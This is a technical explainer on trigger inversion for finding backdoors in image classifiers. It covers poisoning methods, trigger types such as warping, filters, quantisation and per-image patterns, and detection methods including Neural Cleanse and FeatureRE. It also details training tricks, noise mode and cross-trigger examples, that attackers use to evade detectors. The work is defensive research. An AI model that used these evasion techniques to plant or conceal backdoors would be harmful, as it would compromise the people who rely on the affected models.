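# Trigger inversion for warping, filter, invisible and per-image backdoors in image classifiers

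## Backdoors, triggers and the search for a fixed patch

An image classifier is a program, in practice a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a type of road sign or the name of the person in a photograph. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the network. The attacker picks two things in advance: a trigger, which is a change to the input, and a target label. The backdoored network returns the target label when a picture carries the trigger. On ordinary pictures, it gives much the same labels as a network without the backdoor. Some papers call a backdoor a trojan.

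Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard example of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They trained a classifier of US road signs to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it had a small sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than 1%, so testing on clean pictures would not reveal the backdoor.

Trigger inversion is a way to look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. A defender takes the trained model, usually with a few clean images, and searches for an input change that makes the model give those images the same label. This change, called the inverted trigger, may resemble the attacker's trigger or may be a quite different change that also works. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first well-known method, which searches for a small patch of fixed pixels. Attackers have since used triggers that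 bend a picture, recolour it, reduce its number of colours or alter each picture differently. It is much less obvious what a defender should search for when the trigger is one of these.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Poisoning the training data requires the least from an attacker. He adds pictures with the trigger and the target label to the training set, and whoever trains on that set unknowingly teaches the network to associate the two. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who knew neither the network's design nor the rest of its training data. About 50 poisoned photographs in a face-recognition set of some 600,000 were enough to make the trigger work more than 90% of the time. Anyone who looks through the data may notice that such pictures have the wrong labels. Barni, Kallas and Tondi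 (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, showed that the attacker can leave the labels unchanged if he alters only pictures that already belong to the target class, though he then has to alter many more of them.

An attacker who runs the training has more freedom. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends a network design to a contractor and gets trained weights back, and another who downloads a ready-made model and adapts it to a new task. Adaptation did not remove their backdoor. After retraining on Swedish road signs, their classifier for American signs still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. Many of the fainter triggers described below come from papers that assume the attacker controls training, because a network does not reliably learn a very slight change from poisoned data alone. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan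 and Shmatikov, 2020) added a third method, in which the attacker puts malicious code in the software that computes the training loss, without seeing the data or the resulting model.

In Gu and colleagues' account, users protect themselves by testing the model on held-out pictures and accepting it if its accuracy reaches an agreed level. This test does not detect a backdoor, because the held-out pictures do not carry the trigger.

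### What the defender has to work with

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022), which introduces the method FeatureRE, sets out the usual assumptions. The defender has full access to the model, including its inner workings, and a small set of clean, correctly labelled pictures for each class, which they could collect from the internet. The number needed varies. FeatureRE needs ten pictures per class to repair a model, while *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports detection rates above 90% in most of its cases with one picture per label.

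The defender has neither the poisoned training data nor any triggered images, and does not know the trigger, the target label or whether there is a backdoor at all. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the target label as unknown and runs its search once for every label.

Because inversion needs so little, it doesn't matter how the backdoor got into the model. Cleaning the training data is no help when a model arrives already trained, and a defender who screens inputs at run time has to wait for an attack and run a test on every picture. Inversion happens before deployment. If the inverted trigger is a good one, it also helps the defender counter the backdoor as well as detect it. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) names two ways to do this. The defender can fine-tune the model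 on pictures that carry the inverted trigger and have their true labels, so that the model unlearns the backdoor, or strip the trigger from incoming pictures.

All of this assumes that the attacker did not plan for the particular defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the backdoor to break the assumption the defence relies on.

### The trigger as a function

Write M for the model, x for a clean picture and y for its true label. A trigger is then a function F from pictures to pictures, and with yₜ as the target label a working backdoor satisfies

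M(x) = y  and  M(F(x)) = yₜ.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define F very broadly, to include flipping a picture, swapping its pixels, squeezing it or colouring it. They also allow triggers that occur in unaltered pictures, such as a car of a rare colour, but the work on inversion mostly concerns changes that the attacker applies.

An all-to-one backdoor sends every triggered image to the same class. In an all-to-all backdoor, the target label depends on the true label and is typically the next class in the list. To cover label-dependent backdoors, a defender has to search over pairs of source and target classes. GTSRB, a set of German road signs that several of these papers use, has 43 classes, so this means searching 1,806 ordered pairs, compared with 43 targets for an all-to-one backdoor.

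Inversion then means finding an F that satisfies the second condition, given M and a few clean images. This is too easy without further limits on F. For example, if F ignores its input and always returns a photograph of an aeroplane, even a clean classifier will label the result "aeroplane", so finding this F tells the defender nothing. A method therefore has to restrict which functions count as triggers, based on a guess about what attackers do. A restriction that is too narrow excludes the real trigger, and one that is too wide lets the search return changes that would fool a clean model just as well.

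### What each kind of trigger does to a picture

**Patch.** The trigger in *BadNets* replaces a few pixels with fixed values, for instance a small square in a corner. Most papers write it with a mask m and a pattern t:

x' = (1 − m)x + mt,

where the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the picture stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern takes its place. The pair (m, t) is the same for every picture, and the mask covers very little of it.

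**Blend.** Chen and colleagues mix a second image k into the picture, x' = αk + (1 − α)x. They tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise as k. With α at 0.1, a pixel of brightness 200 blended with a pattern pixel of 50 becomes 185. This is the patch formula with m equal to α everywhere, so the mask is faint and covers the entire picture.

**Sinusoidal signal.** The SIG trigger of Barni and colleagues adds a faint wave v to a picture x, giving x' = x + v, where v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/w) at row i and column j of a picture w pixels wide. On road signs they used a strength Δ of 20, on a brightness scale that runs to 255, and a frequency f of 6, which puts six soft vertical ripples across the sign. They describe the result as almost, but not perfectly, invisible. SIG adds to the pixels instead of replacing them, but here too one fixed array describes the change to every picture.

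**Filter.** In the UNICORN paper, Wang and colleagues test three Instagram filters (1977, Kelvin and Moon) and credit the idea to Liu and colleagues. A filter recolours the whole picture by a rule that changes dark and bright pixels by different amounts, so no single pattern of replacement pixels reproduces the effect on two different photographs.

**Style transfer.** *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents DFST, an attack that makes a picture look as if it was taken at sunset. It uses a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that translate between two collections of images. One network turns ordinary pictures into sunset pictures and the other turns them back. They are trained so that the round trip returns the original, so the attacker doesn't need matching pairs of ordinary and sunset pictures. The first network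 is the trigger generator, the general name for a neural network that turns a clean picture into a triggered one. It changes almost every pixel, and no short formula describes the change.

**Warping.** The trigger of Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, adds no content. It moves what is there. Let w(p) be a small displacement for each position p; the new picture then takes its colour at p from the old picture at p + w(p):

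x'(p) = x(p + w(p)).

The experimenters make a smooth field w by drawing random displacements on a coarse 4 by 4 grid of points, scaling them to the desired strength and interpolating between them to the size of the picture. They use the same field for all pictures, but the pixel changes depend on the picture, since a slight warp alters nothing across a blank sky and a lot along a sharp edge. The trained network responds to this one field. When the experimenters warped the pictures with other random fields, it still gave the right class 93.55% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

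**Quantisation.** Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, reduce the number of brightness levels per colour channel. Going from the usual 8 bits to d bits, with n = 2ᵈ − 1, each value becomes

x' = 255 · round(nx/255) / n.

The default is d = 5, which leaves 32 levels. A value of 100 becomes 98.7, and before dithering no value moves by more than about 4. Dithering, the second step, passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, which hides the bands that would otherwise show in smooth areas. In the paper's inspection test on road signs, viewers were wrong about whether a picture was clean or altered 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give, compared with 30.9% for WaNet and 5.0% for a patch.

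**Generated per-image patterns.** With the triggers of Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, usually shortened to IAD, the attacker trains a generator g that looks at a picture and draws a pattern for it:

x' = (1 − m)x + m·g(x).

This is the patch formula with t replaced by g(x). It is harder to invert than it looks because the patterns must differ markedly from picture to picture, and a pattern made for one picture must fail on another. The second requirement held fairly well in tests. When pictures carried a pattern made for a different picture, the network still classified 88.16% of them correctly on CIFAR-10 and 96.80% on GTSRB.

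**Invisible encoded patterns.** *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) borrows from steganography, the craft of hiding messages in images. Its attack, ISSBA, uses an encoder network that takes a picture and a short string, such as the name of the target label, and returns a nearly identical picture with the string hidden in faint noise. The noise depends on the picture because the encoder learns to put it where it is least visible. Unlike IAD, ISSBA needs only poisoned data. Its definition of sample-specific triggers is also looser, requiring the triggers in any two pictures to differ but allowing one picture's noise to work on another.

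Researchers do not fully agree on how to classify these families. The UNICORN paper puts patch, blend and SIG in pixel space, filters in signal space, warping in feature space and quantisation in numerical space. The FeatureRE paper puts static triggers in input space and everything else in feature space. Cheng and colleagues define a feature-space backdoor as one in which the difference between F(x) and x is not constant. If the difference is plain subtraction, that definition includes the ordinary patch, because painting a white square over a dark corner changes the pixels more than painting it over a pale one. The pair (m, t) does stay constant for a patch. I think most readers of these papers would agree that it is more useful to ask whether one such pair describes the change in every picture.

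A per-image trigger has no such pair, because its pixel changes depend on the picture. Filters, style transfer, warping, quantisation, IAD and ISSBA are all examples.

In all the families, a network may respond to something simpler than the change the attacker applied. Cheng and colleagues found that a network trained on sunset pictures had learned the colour scheme, so a crude purplish filter also triggered the backdoor. In the WaNet work, Nguyen and Tran saw networks learn pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself. Both groups changed their training to suppress these shortcuts. Where a shortcut remains, a defender can invert it without approximating F.

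### The Neural Cleanse search

Wang and colleagues restrict F to the patch formula and ask for the smallest patch that works. For a candidate label yₜ the search solves

minimise over m and t:  L( M((1 − m)x + mt), yₜ ) + r(m),

over the clean pictures x. The loss L, cross-entropy, is low when the model gives yₜ a high probability, and r(m) is a penalty that grows with the size of the mask. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts m and t. Without the penalty the search would succeed for every label, since a mask that covers the whole picture can paste in a picture of the target class. Even with it, every label ends up with some mask, in a clean model too. The evidence therefore lies in a comparison: the defender runs the search for each label and checks whether one mask is abnormally small beside the others. An anomaly index expresses how far a mask stands out, and a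 value above 2 marks the model as backdoored. The reasoning is that moving any road sign to an honest class takes a large change, whereas the backdoor offers a short cut to the target label. It presupposes that one small patch works on all pictures, which per-image triggers need not allow.

### Feature extractor and head

Most later methods use the network's internal computations, so they need to split the network in two. Each layer of a neural network forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. In a convolutional layer, each activation depends on a small area of the previous layer, and the weights are the same at every position in the image. Early layers detect features such as edges, and later layers detect more abstract properties.

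Wang and colleagues, in the FeatureRE paper, call the first part of the network A and the second part B, so that

M(x) = B(A(x)).

A is the feature extractor, which turns a picture x into activations A(x), and B is the head, which turns those activations into a label. The default cut between A and B is at the last convolutional layer. The UNICORN paper cuts at the same place, on the grounds that the representation there is well abstracted. The activations are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per activation, called the feature space.

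Two warped photographs may have no pixel change in common and still produce similar activations, because something in the network must respond to the warp if the head is to return the target label for both. This is the reason to search for the trigger in feature space. Benign features are the activations that carry ordinary evidence about the class, and backdoor features are those that carry the trigger's effect. These definitions leave open whether the two occupy separate activations, or separate directions in feature space, but several inversion methods assume that they do.

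A drawback of feature space is that activations, unlike pixel values, have no known range or visible meaning. FeatureRE points out that one can rescale a network's weights without changing its output, so there is no natural limit to impose on an activation. It therefore searches for a change to the picture at the same time, and represents F by a U-Net, a network that condenses a picture to a coarse summary and then builds a full-sized picture from it.

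### How researchers score a backdoor and an inversion

Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on clean inputs, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the attacker intends. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' BppAttack paper reports a benign accuracy of 94.88% for a network without a backdoor and 94.54% for one with their backdoor, which has an ASR of 99.91%. In the same comparison, WaNet has a benign accuracy of 94.15% and an ASR of 99.55%. Such small drops in benign accuracy would not alarm a user who had no backdoor-free network to compare with.

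ASR means something slightly different for all-to-all backdoors, because the network has to recognise the true class before it can output the next one, so its ordinary mistakes lower the ASR. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces on which a network without a backdoor reaches only 79.14% accuracy, BppAttack has an ASR of 99.99% in the all-to-one version and 78.72% in the all-to-all version. The second figure nearly equals the all-to-all network's benign accuracy of 78.84%, so it isn't evidence of a weak backdoor.

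The obvious measure of an inversion is the ASR of the inverted trigger, which is the share of clean pictures that the model assigns to the label under test once the trigger is applied. The aeroplane photograph from earlier would score close to 100%, so a high ASR alone is weak evidence that the defender has found the attacker's trigger.

Feature distance addresses that weakness. If G is the inverted trigger and F the attacker's, feature distance is the average distance between the activations A(G(x)) and A(F(x)) over a set of pictures. A low value means that the two triggers produce similar activations in the network. Because activations have no fixed scale, feature distance can be used to rank two inversion methods on one model, but it is a poor way to compare results across models. The target-label hit rate, which Xu and colleagues abbreviate as DSR, is the share of trials in which the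 inverted trigger points to the true target label. With ten classes, random guessing would score 10%, and the hit rate can be high even when the inverted trigger looks nothing like the original.

Someone who downloads a suspect model can measure only the ASR of the inverted trigger. Feature distance requires the attacker's trigger, and the hit rate requires the true target label. Researchers have both because they planted the backdoors themselves.

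## The case for searching for a small fixed patch, and where it breaks

Neural Cleanse looks for one small patch that makes the classifier give every clean image the same label. Most later searches kept this assumption about the trigger, and it is still a good one for some backdoors.

### Why a small patch is a sensible guess

If the attacker's trigger is a patch, it already sends every picture to the target label, so the smallest patch that does the same cannot be larger. Labels without a backdoor need a much larger change. When Nguyen and Tran ran the search on a clean CIFAR-10 model, the pattern it returned for "airplane" looked roughly like an aeroplane and was big enough to overwrite whatever else was in the picture. A defender can therefore use patch size to identify a backdoored label without knowing the trigger's shape, colour or position.

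Neural Cleanse adjusts the size penalty during the search so that the patch still changes the model's output to the label being tested on more than 99% of clean pictures. It measures the size of each label's mask by adding up the mask's values, then compares the sizes across labels. Suppose five labels have masks of size 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 5 and 10, with a median of 10. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is its distance divided by 1.4826 times that median distance (the constant puts the result on the scale of a standard deviation), so here it is 80/14.8, or about 5.4. In tests on six backdoored models that classify digits, road signs or faces, the index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for the clean versions. However, in a model that recognises 1,283 people, the method flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor as well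 as the target.

The defender doesn't need the attacker's exact pixels either. In the four models with a small white square as the trigger, the inverted trigger appeared in the same place as the square, with a few pixels missing or the wrong colour. The other two models had triggers designed to excite chosen neurons. Their inverted masks had sizes of 311 and 574, compared with 3,481 and 3,598 for the attacker's, and lay in a different part of the picture. All six inverted triggers had an ASR above 97.5%. Many changes similar to the trigger also activate the backdoor, because the network does not learn the trigger's precise outline, and the search only has to find one such change. In the UNICORN paper, Wang and colleagues also report that backdoors respond to inexact triggers, more so for filters, warps and quantisation than for pixel-space triggers such as patches. That should help a defender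 whose search can only approximate a filter, warp or quantisation trigger.

Patches also suit physical attacks. An attacker who wants to fool a car's camera can put a sticker on a road sign but cannot easily apply an Instagram filter to it. A warp can survive being photographed, though. Nguyen and Tran used a phone to photograph 50 clean and 50 warped images displayed on a screen. Their network still classified 98% of the clean ones correctly and 96% of the warped ones as the target label. But they had warped the image files beforehand, and bending a real road sign in the right way would be much harder.

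### Searching without a mask

The argument from size assumes that the search finds the smallest patch. In 2022, Tao, Shen and colleagues showed in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* that Neural Cleanse often doesn't. It multiplies the mask m and the pattern t together, so changing t barely alters the picture where m is close to 0, and changing m does nothing where t happens to match the picture. Gradient descent then tends to settle on a poor solution with faint changes almost everywhere. To make a clean CIFAR-10 model classify aeroplanes as dogs, Neural Cleanse changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, and this worked on 66% of the pictures. Most of the changes were faint, and when the experimenters removed the faintest ones first, the ASR began to fall quickly once 150 pixels were left. Tao and colleagues' method changed 39 pixels and worked on 83%.

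Their method drops the mask and adds a change directly to each pixel. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1,

x' = clip( x + ½(tanh u + 1) − ½(tanh v + 1) ),

where clip keeps the result between 0 and 1, and u and v are free numbers for each pixel and colour channel. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is flat at both ends. A very negative u therefore adds nothing, a large u adds the maximum, and v does the same for subtraction. A single tanh that ran from full subtraction to full addition would be simpler, but "no change" would then lie on the steepest part of the curve, where the search is unlikely to stay. With two curves, "no change" is at a flat end of both. The penalty adds up gentler versions of the same curves over all pixels, which pushes most of the changes to zero.

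On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Tao and colleagues compared their search with Neural Cleanse on eight pairs of classes in a clean model. The Neural Cleanse triggers changed more than 25,000 of about 50,000 pixels and worked on 42.25% of unseen pictures on average. The triggers from their search changed between 432 and 822 pixels and worked on 62.26%. The gain in detecting backdoors was smaller, with accuracy rising by 2% on 300 models from the TrojAI competition when they added their search to K-arm, a descendant of Neural Cleanse that was already close to 90% accurate.

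That ImageNet model had no backdoor, but an 822-pixel trigger made it classify 70% of unseen loggerhead turtle images as kangaroos. A small trigger is therefore not evidence of an attack by itself. These triggers only had to move images from one class to one other, which is easier than moving images from every class, but they still show why a defender has to compare trigger sizes across labels instead of flagging any trigger below a fixed size.

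### When the size penalty rejects the trigger

A trigger that halves the brightness of the whole picture fits the patch formula x' = (1 − m)x + mt exactly, with m = 0.5 and t = 0, but its mask covers every pixel. On a 32 by 32 picture the mask values add up to 512, compared with 16 for a solid 4 by 4 patch. The penalty on mask size pushes the search away from this solution. Even if the search found it, a mask that large would not stand out from those of the clean labels.

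Wang and colleagues found this limit in the Neural Cleanse paper by enlarging a plain white square. On 32 by 32 pixel GTSRB pictures, the inverted mask no longer stood out from those of the clean labels once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture. The limit depends on how large a mask is needed to move pictures to a clean label. It was 18% of the picture for handwritten digits and 39% for the model that recognizes 1,283 faces. A faint trigger can cover the entire picture and still have a small mask. For example, a blend with α = 0.1 covers all 1,024 pixels but has a mask size of 102, smaller than that of a 12 by 12 square.

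Weakening the penalty enough to allow halved brightness would also let the search use a mask of 0.5 everywhere to blend a half-strength aeroplane into every picture. Even a clean model may well label the result "aeroplane". The search would then accept the attacker's trigger, but its results would give the defender no reason to suspect one label more than another.

### When no mask and pattern can express the trigger

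The patch formula cannot reproduce some other triggers, however weak the penalty is. For example, suppose the same pixel has the value 0.4 in one picture and 0.6 in another. A filter that raises contrast by the rule x' = 1.5x − 0.25 changes these values to 0.35 and 0.65, which widens the gap between them from 0.2 to 0.3. The patch formula multiplies the gap by 1 − m, which is at most 1, so it cannot widen it. The best it can do is leave the pixel unchanged and miss both values by 0.05.

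Neural Cleanse also uses one mask value for all three colour channels of a pixel, which restricts the colour filters it can reproduce. If a filter halves the blue and leaves the red unchanged, the blue needs m = 0.5 and the red needs m = 0.

Under a warp, a pixel's new value depends on its neighbours, but the patch formula uses only the pixel's old value. Suppose that the warp copies each pixel from the one on its right. Two pictures both have the value 0.5 at some position, but the pixel to the right is 0.1 in one and 0.9 in the other. After the warp, the two pictures should have 0.1 and 0.9 at that position. The patch formula gives both the same new value because their old values are equal. If that new value is 0.5, it is off by 0.4 in each picture. WaNet's real displacements are mostly fractions of a pixel, and the new value is a weighted average of the surrounding pixels, which makes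 the errors smaller but doesn't remove them. IAD also leads to such errors, because its generator can draw different patterns for two pictures that have the same value at a pixel.

A purely additive search, such as that of Tao and colleagues, cannot express halved brightness. Halving subtracts 0.1 from a pixel of 0.2 and 0.4 from a pixel of 0.8, so no single number is right for both. Subtracting 0.4 from both gives the right value for the bright pixel, but clipping turns the dark one black, an error of 0.1. Addition does express the SIG wave exactly, whereas the patch formula can only approximate it, because the amount the formula adds depends on the pixel's original value. With a white pattern and a mask of 0.1, for example, it adds 0.08 to a pixel of 0.2 but only 0.02 to a pixel of 0.8.

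These examples prove that the search cannot return the attacker's function, but it may still find a working trigger, because that depends on how the network responds, and a small pixel error is a poor guide to the response. BppAttack's quantisation changes brightness values only slightly, so an unchanged image is very close to the triggered one in pixel terms, yet it does not activate the backdoor. Neural Cleanse's formula does not express the wave that SIG adds, but in the UNICORN paper's tests, the triggers it inverted for SIG had an ASR of 89.69%.

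### Training against reusable patterns

Whether a fixed pattern works on a backdoored network depends largely on how the attacker trained it. In both WaNet and IAD, Nguyen and Tran added training examples that stop the network from relying on a shortcut all triggered images share.

WaNet uses a training method called noise mode. In each round of training, about 10% of the pictures receive the attacker's warp and the target label. Another 20% receive the same warp with random displacements added, and keep their true labels. Warping leaves slight traces in the pixels of both groups, so the network can't rely on those traces and has to learn the particular warp. Without noise mode, the backdoor worked just as well, but Neural Cleanse detected it. The inverted trigger was a set of scattered points, much smaller than the inverted trigger for a clean model. With noise mode, the inverted trigger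 for the target label was larger and looked like a clean model's.

IAD uses what Nguyen and Tran call a cross-trigger test. They take a picture x with label y, choose another picture x′ at random, and use the generator g to make a pattern for x′. They then put that pattern on x and train the network to output y. About a tenth of the training examples are of this kind, and another tenth carry their own pattern and the target label. To classify both groups correctly, the network has to distinguish a picture's own pattern from one made for another picture. When used for evaluation, the test measures accuracy on pictures that carry another picture's pattern.

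A second term in the training loss makes the patterns differ:

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖.

This term is large when two different pictures receive nearly the same pattern. When Nguyen and Tran removed the term but kept the cross-trigger examples, the generator drew the same pattern for every picture. The network then had to give two different answers to the same input, and all its accuracies stayed at 10%, no better than guessing. When they removed the cross-trigger examples but kept the term, the patterns still varied, but any of them worked on any picture. Accuracy in the cross-trigger test was about 10%, and Neural Cleanse easily detected the model, with an anomaly index of 9.43, so varying the patterns does not protect a backdoor if the network accepts any pattern on any picture.

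The attacker can control how strongly the patterns resist reuse. Raising the share of cross-trigger examples from 2.5% to 50% increased accuracy in the cross-trigger test from 80% to 93%. But the training covers only patterns that the generator produces, just as noise mode covers only random variations of the warp. Neural Cleanse can try any patch, including ones that neither kind of training penalised.

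### How the fixed-patch searches performed

UNICORN (Wang and colleagues) compares Neural Cleanse with three of its descendants, K-arm, TABOR and a method that adds a topological prior, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 models. All of them search for a small static pattern in the pixels. Each of three attacks was tested with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models. The table shows how many backdoored models each method detected and how many clean models it wrongly flagged. Each method's count of wrongly flagged models was the same for all three attacks.

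| Method | Patch (of 20) | 1977 filter (of 20) | WaNet (of 20) | False alarms (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| K-arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Topological | 18 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Neural Cleanse classified 95% of the models correctly for patches, 52.5% for the filter and 67.5% for WaNet. Half of the models were clean, so a method that never flagged a model as backdoored would score 50%. K-arm scored 100% on patches, 50% on the filter and 72.5% on WaNet. In the same order, TABOR scored 92.5%, 55% and 50%, and the topological method scored 92.5%, 57.5% and 70%. UNICORN, which searches more widely, scored above 90% on all three attacks in the same test.

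The ASR of the inverted triggers follows a similar pattern. For patch, blend and SIG, all four methods scored between 86% and 95% on test pictures not used in the search. They scored between 63% and 74% for the three filters, between 61% and 65% for WaNet, and between 49% and 61% for BppAttack. A patch that works on about six in ten pictures in a WaNet model may have nothing to do with the warp. In a CIFAR-10 model with no backdoor that Tao and colleagues studied, Neural Cleanse triggers worked on 65.52% of the pictures on average. The comparison is rough, because it involves a different network and triggers that moved only one class at a time.

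The descendants of Neural Cleanse change how it searches, but none does well outside pixel space, which suggests that the form of the trigger is the main obstacle. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by adding one of UNICORN's constraints, on the network's inner activations, to Neural Cleanse. For the 1977 filter, the inverted trigger's ASR rose from 63.63% to 70.35%, but detection accuracy rose only from 52.5% to 55%. FeatureRE, also by Wang and colleagues, likewise identifies the assumption of a static pattern in the input as the problem.

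### Why Neural Cleanse still detected eight warping backdoors

Neural Cleanse detected 8 of the 20 WaNet models, which is surprising if the patch formula cannot express a warp. Luck is an unlikely explanation. Neural Cleanse flagged nine of the 40 models in total, and if it had picked those nine at random, eight or more would have been backdoored only about 1% of the time.

Wang and colleagues may have trained some or all of the models without noise mode. They give the warping strength (0.5) and the grid size (4), which match the original attack, but they don't say whether they used noise mode. Nguyen and Tran had found that Neural Cleanse detects WaNet models trained without noise mode. That would explain the eight models it detected, but would make the twelve it missed harder to explain.

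The results of Tao and colleagues suggest instead that Neural Cleanse missed small fixed triggers that its own formula could at least have approximated. They tested the four WaNet models that Nguyen and Tran had published, one for each of four datasets. Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, all below the threshold of 2, in agreement with the original paper. The maskless search flagged all four models, with indices of 2.25 for CIFAR-10 and between 2.59 and 3.15 for the others. Tao and colleagues inspected the models and concluded that they had picked up simple features such as curly lines. The models had passed Neural Cleanse in the original tests, so they had presumably been trained with noise mode. If the finding holds, noise mode had not removed every shortcut, but four models are a small sample and 2.25 is not far above the threshold.

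On this account, each of the 20 networks learned its own mixture of the warp and simpler cues, and Neural Cleanse succeeded where the simpler cues were strong and easy to find. I find this the most convincing explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nguyen and Tran trained eight CIFAR-10 models with different random warps, and the backdoor worked almost equally well in all of them, with an ASR of 99.40% ± 0.21. They did not report an anomaly index for each model, which would have shown how much the chance of detection varies between warps. There is also some doubt about the count itself, because Wang and colleagues do not state their rule for deciding that Neural Cleanse had detected a model, or say whether the label it flagged was the attacker's target.

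Running the maskless search on the twelve models that Neural Cleanse missed would help show whether the optimisation or the formula is the bigger weakness. If the search flagged most of them, the bigger weakness would be the optimisation, at least for WaNet. The filter results are harder to explain by poor optimisation, because none of the four methods detected more than 5 of the 20 models.

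## The view that every trigger leaves a fixed pattern in feature space

The fixed-patch searches do badly on warps and filters, where no single mask and pattern describes the change in every picture. FeatureRE, by Wang and colleagues, still uses a mask and pattern but applies them to the network's activations instead of its input.

### The argument for a hyperplane

Wang and colleagues start from the fact that a trigger works whatever else the picture contains. Once the trigger's features are present, the network returns the target label regardless of the other features. One can therefore change the benign features without disturbing the backdoor, and the paper calls the two kinds of features orthogonal. It concludes that triggered pictures lie on or near the set

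H = { a : m·a = m·t }.

Here a is the list of activations at the last convolutional layer, m selects some of them, and t gives the values that the selected activations take. The other activations can take any value. If m selects a single activation, H is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. If m selects several, H has even fewer dimensions, but the paper uses that word for it too.

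Suppose the layer has only four neurons, with activations a₁ to a₄. The head computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The target class's score is 2a₄, and the scores of the three other classes are a₁, a₂ and a₃, which never exceed 3. A trigger that sets a₄ to 5 gives the target class a score of 10, so the classifier picks it for every picture. The mask (0, 0, 0, 1) and the pattern (0, 0, 0, 5) describe this backdoor completely.

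However, a₄ = 2 would also work, because 4 is greater than 3, and so would any value above 1.5. To work on every picture, the trigger has to push a₄ past a threshold, but not to the same value each time. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), which proposes a detector that needs no inversion, gives the general condition as an inequality. The shift that the trigger causes in the activations has to raise the target's score above every other score by some margin. The hyperplane claim is stronger, and only experiments can settle whether real triggers produce values that close to a single one.

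### What six backdoored networks looked like

Wang and colleagues studied ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with six attacks: a patch, a filter, WaNet, SIG, IAD and a clean-label attack, which poisons pictures without changing their labels. They plotted the activations of clean and triggered pictures in three dimensions. For two of the axes, they applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to clean training pictures. For the third, they used SHAP, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output, to pick the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor. The third axis is the overall size of those neurons' activations, ‖m·A(F(x))‖.

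In all six plots, most triggered pictures lay in a flat layer at a similar height, while the clean pictures did not. This is striking for IAD, which by design adds a different pattern to every picture.

The plots support a weaker claim than the formula for H, namely that very different triggers produce a response of fairly constant strength in a small group of late neurons. Constant strength does not imply a fixed pattern, since two neurons with activations (3, 4), (4, 3) or (5, 0) have the same overall size of 5 each time. The experimenters also used the real trigger to choose neurons that respond to it, so some contrast with clean pictures was to be expected.

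### How the search works

A defender has no triggered pictures and can't use SHAP in this way. FeatureRE instead has to find the mask, the pattern and an image change that produces them, all at once. For a candidate target label yₜ it solves

minimise over F and m:  L( B((1 − m)a + mt), yₜ ),  with t = the mean of m·A(F(x)),

where a = A(x) comes from a clean picture and the mean runs over the clean pictures. F is a U-Net that turns a clean picture into a candidate triggered one. There are three limits on the solution:

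- The image change, ‖F(x) − x‖, must be at most 0.15, because attackers usually want triggered pictures to look like the originals.
- The spread, which is the standard deviation of the masked activations across the generated pictures, must be at most 0.25, so that these pictures stay close to one hyperplane.
- The mask must cover at most 5% of the layer.

The search takes up to 400 rounds for each pair of source and target classes. In each round, it updates the U-Net by gradient descent with the mask fixed, then updates the mask. Each limit adds a penalty to the loss only while the current solution exceeds that limit. Like Neural Cleanse, the search adjusts the weight of each penalty as it runs. To save time, Wang and colleagues use a scheduler from K-arm that concentrates the search on the labels that look most promising.

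The image limit is fairly loose. The distance is a mean squared error on normalised pictures, and for CIFAR-10 one normalised unit is about a fifth of the brightness range. An error of 0.15 allows a typical change of about 20 brightness levels out of 255 at every pixel, which is enough for a warp or a faint pattern. The limit still excludes the halved brightness that the Neural Cleanse penalty ruled out, since halving a mid-grey picture gives an error of about 1.6, so the U-Net would have to find a weaker change that produces similar activations.

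In the four-neuron example, suppose that the U-Net generates three pictures in which a₄ is 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1. The standard deviation is about 0.08, so the solution passes the spread limit. If a₄ is 1, 5 and 9 instead, the standard deviation is about 3.3 and the solution fails. The mean is 5 in both cases, so both give the same pattern t, and the loss is the same apart from the penalties. Yet in the second case, the picture with a₄ = 1 gives the target a score of only 2, which loses to any class that scores 3. (The example ignores the mask limit, as one neuron in four is 25% of the layer.)

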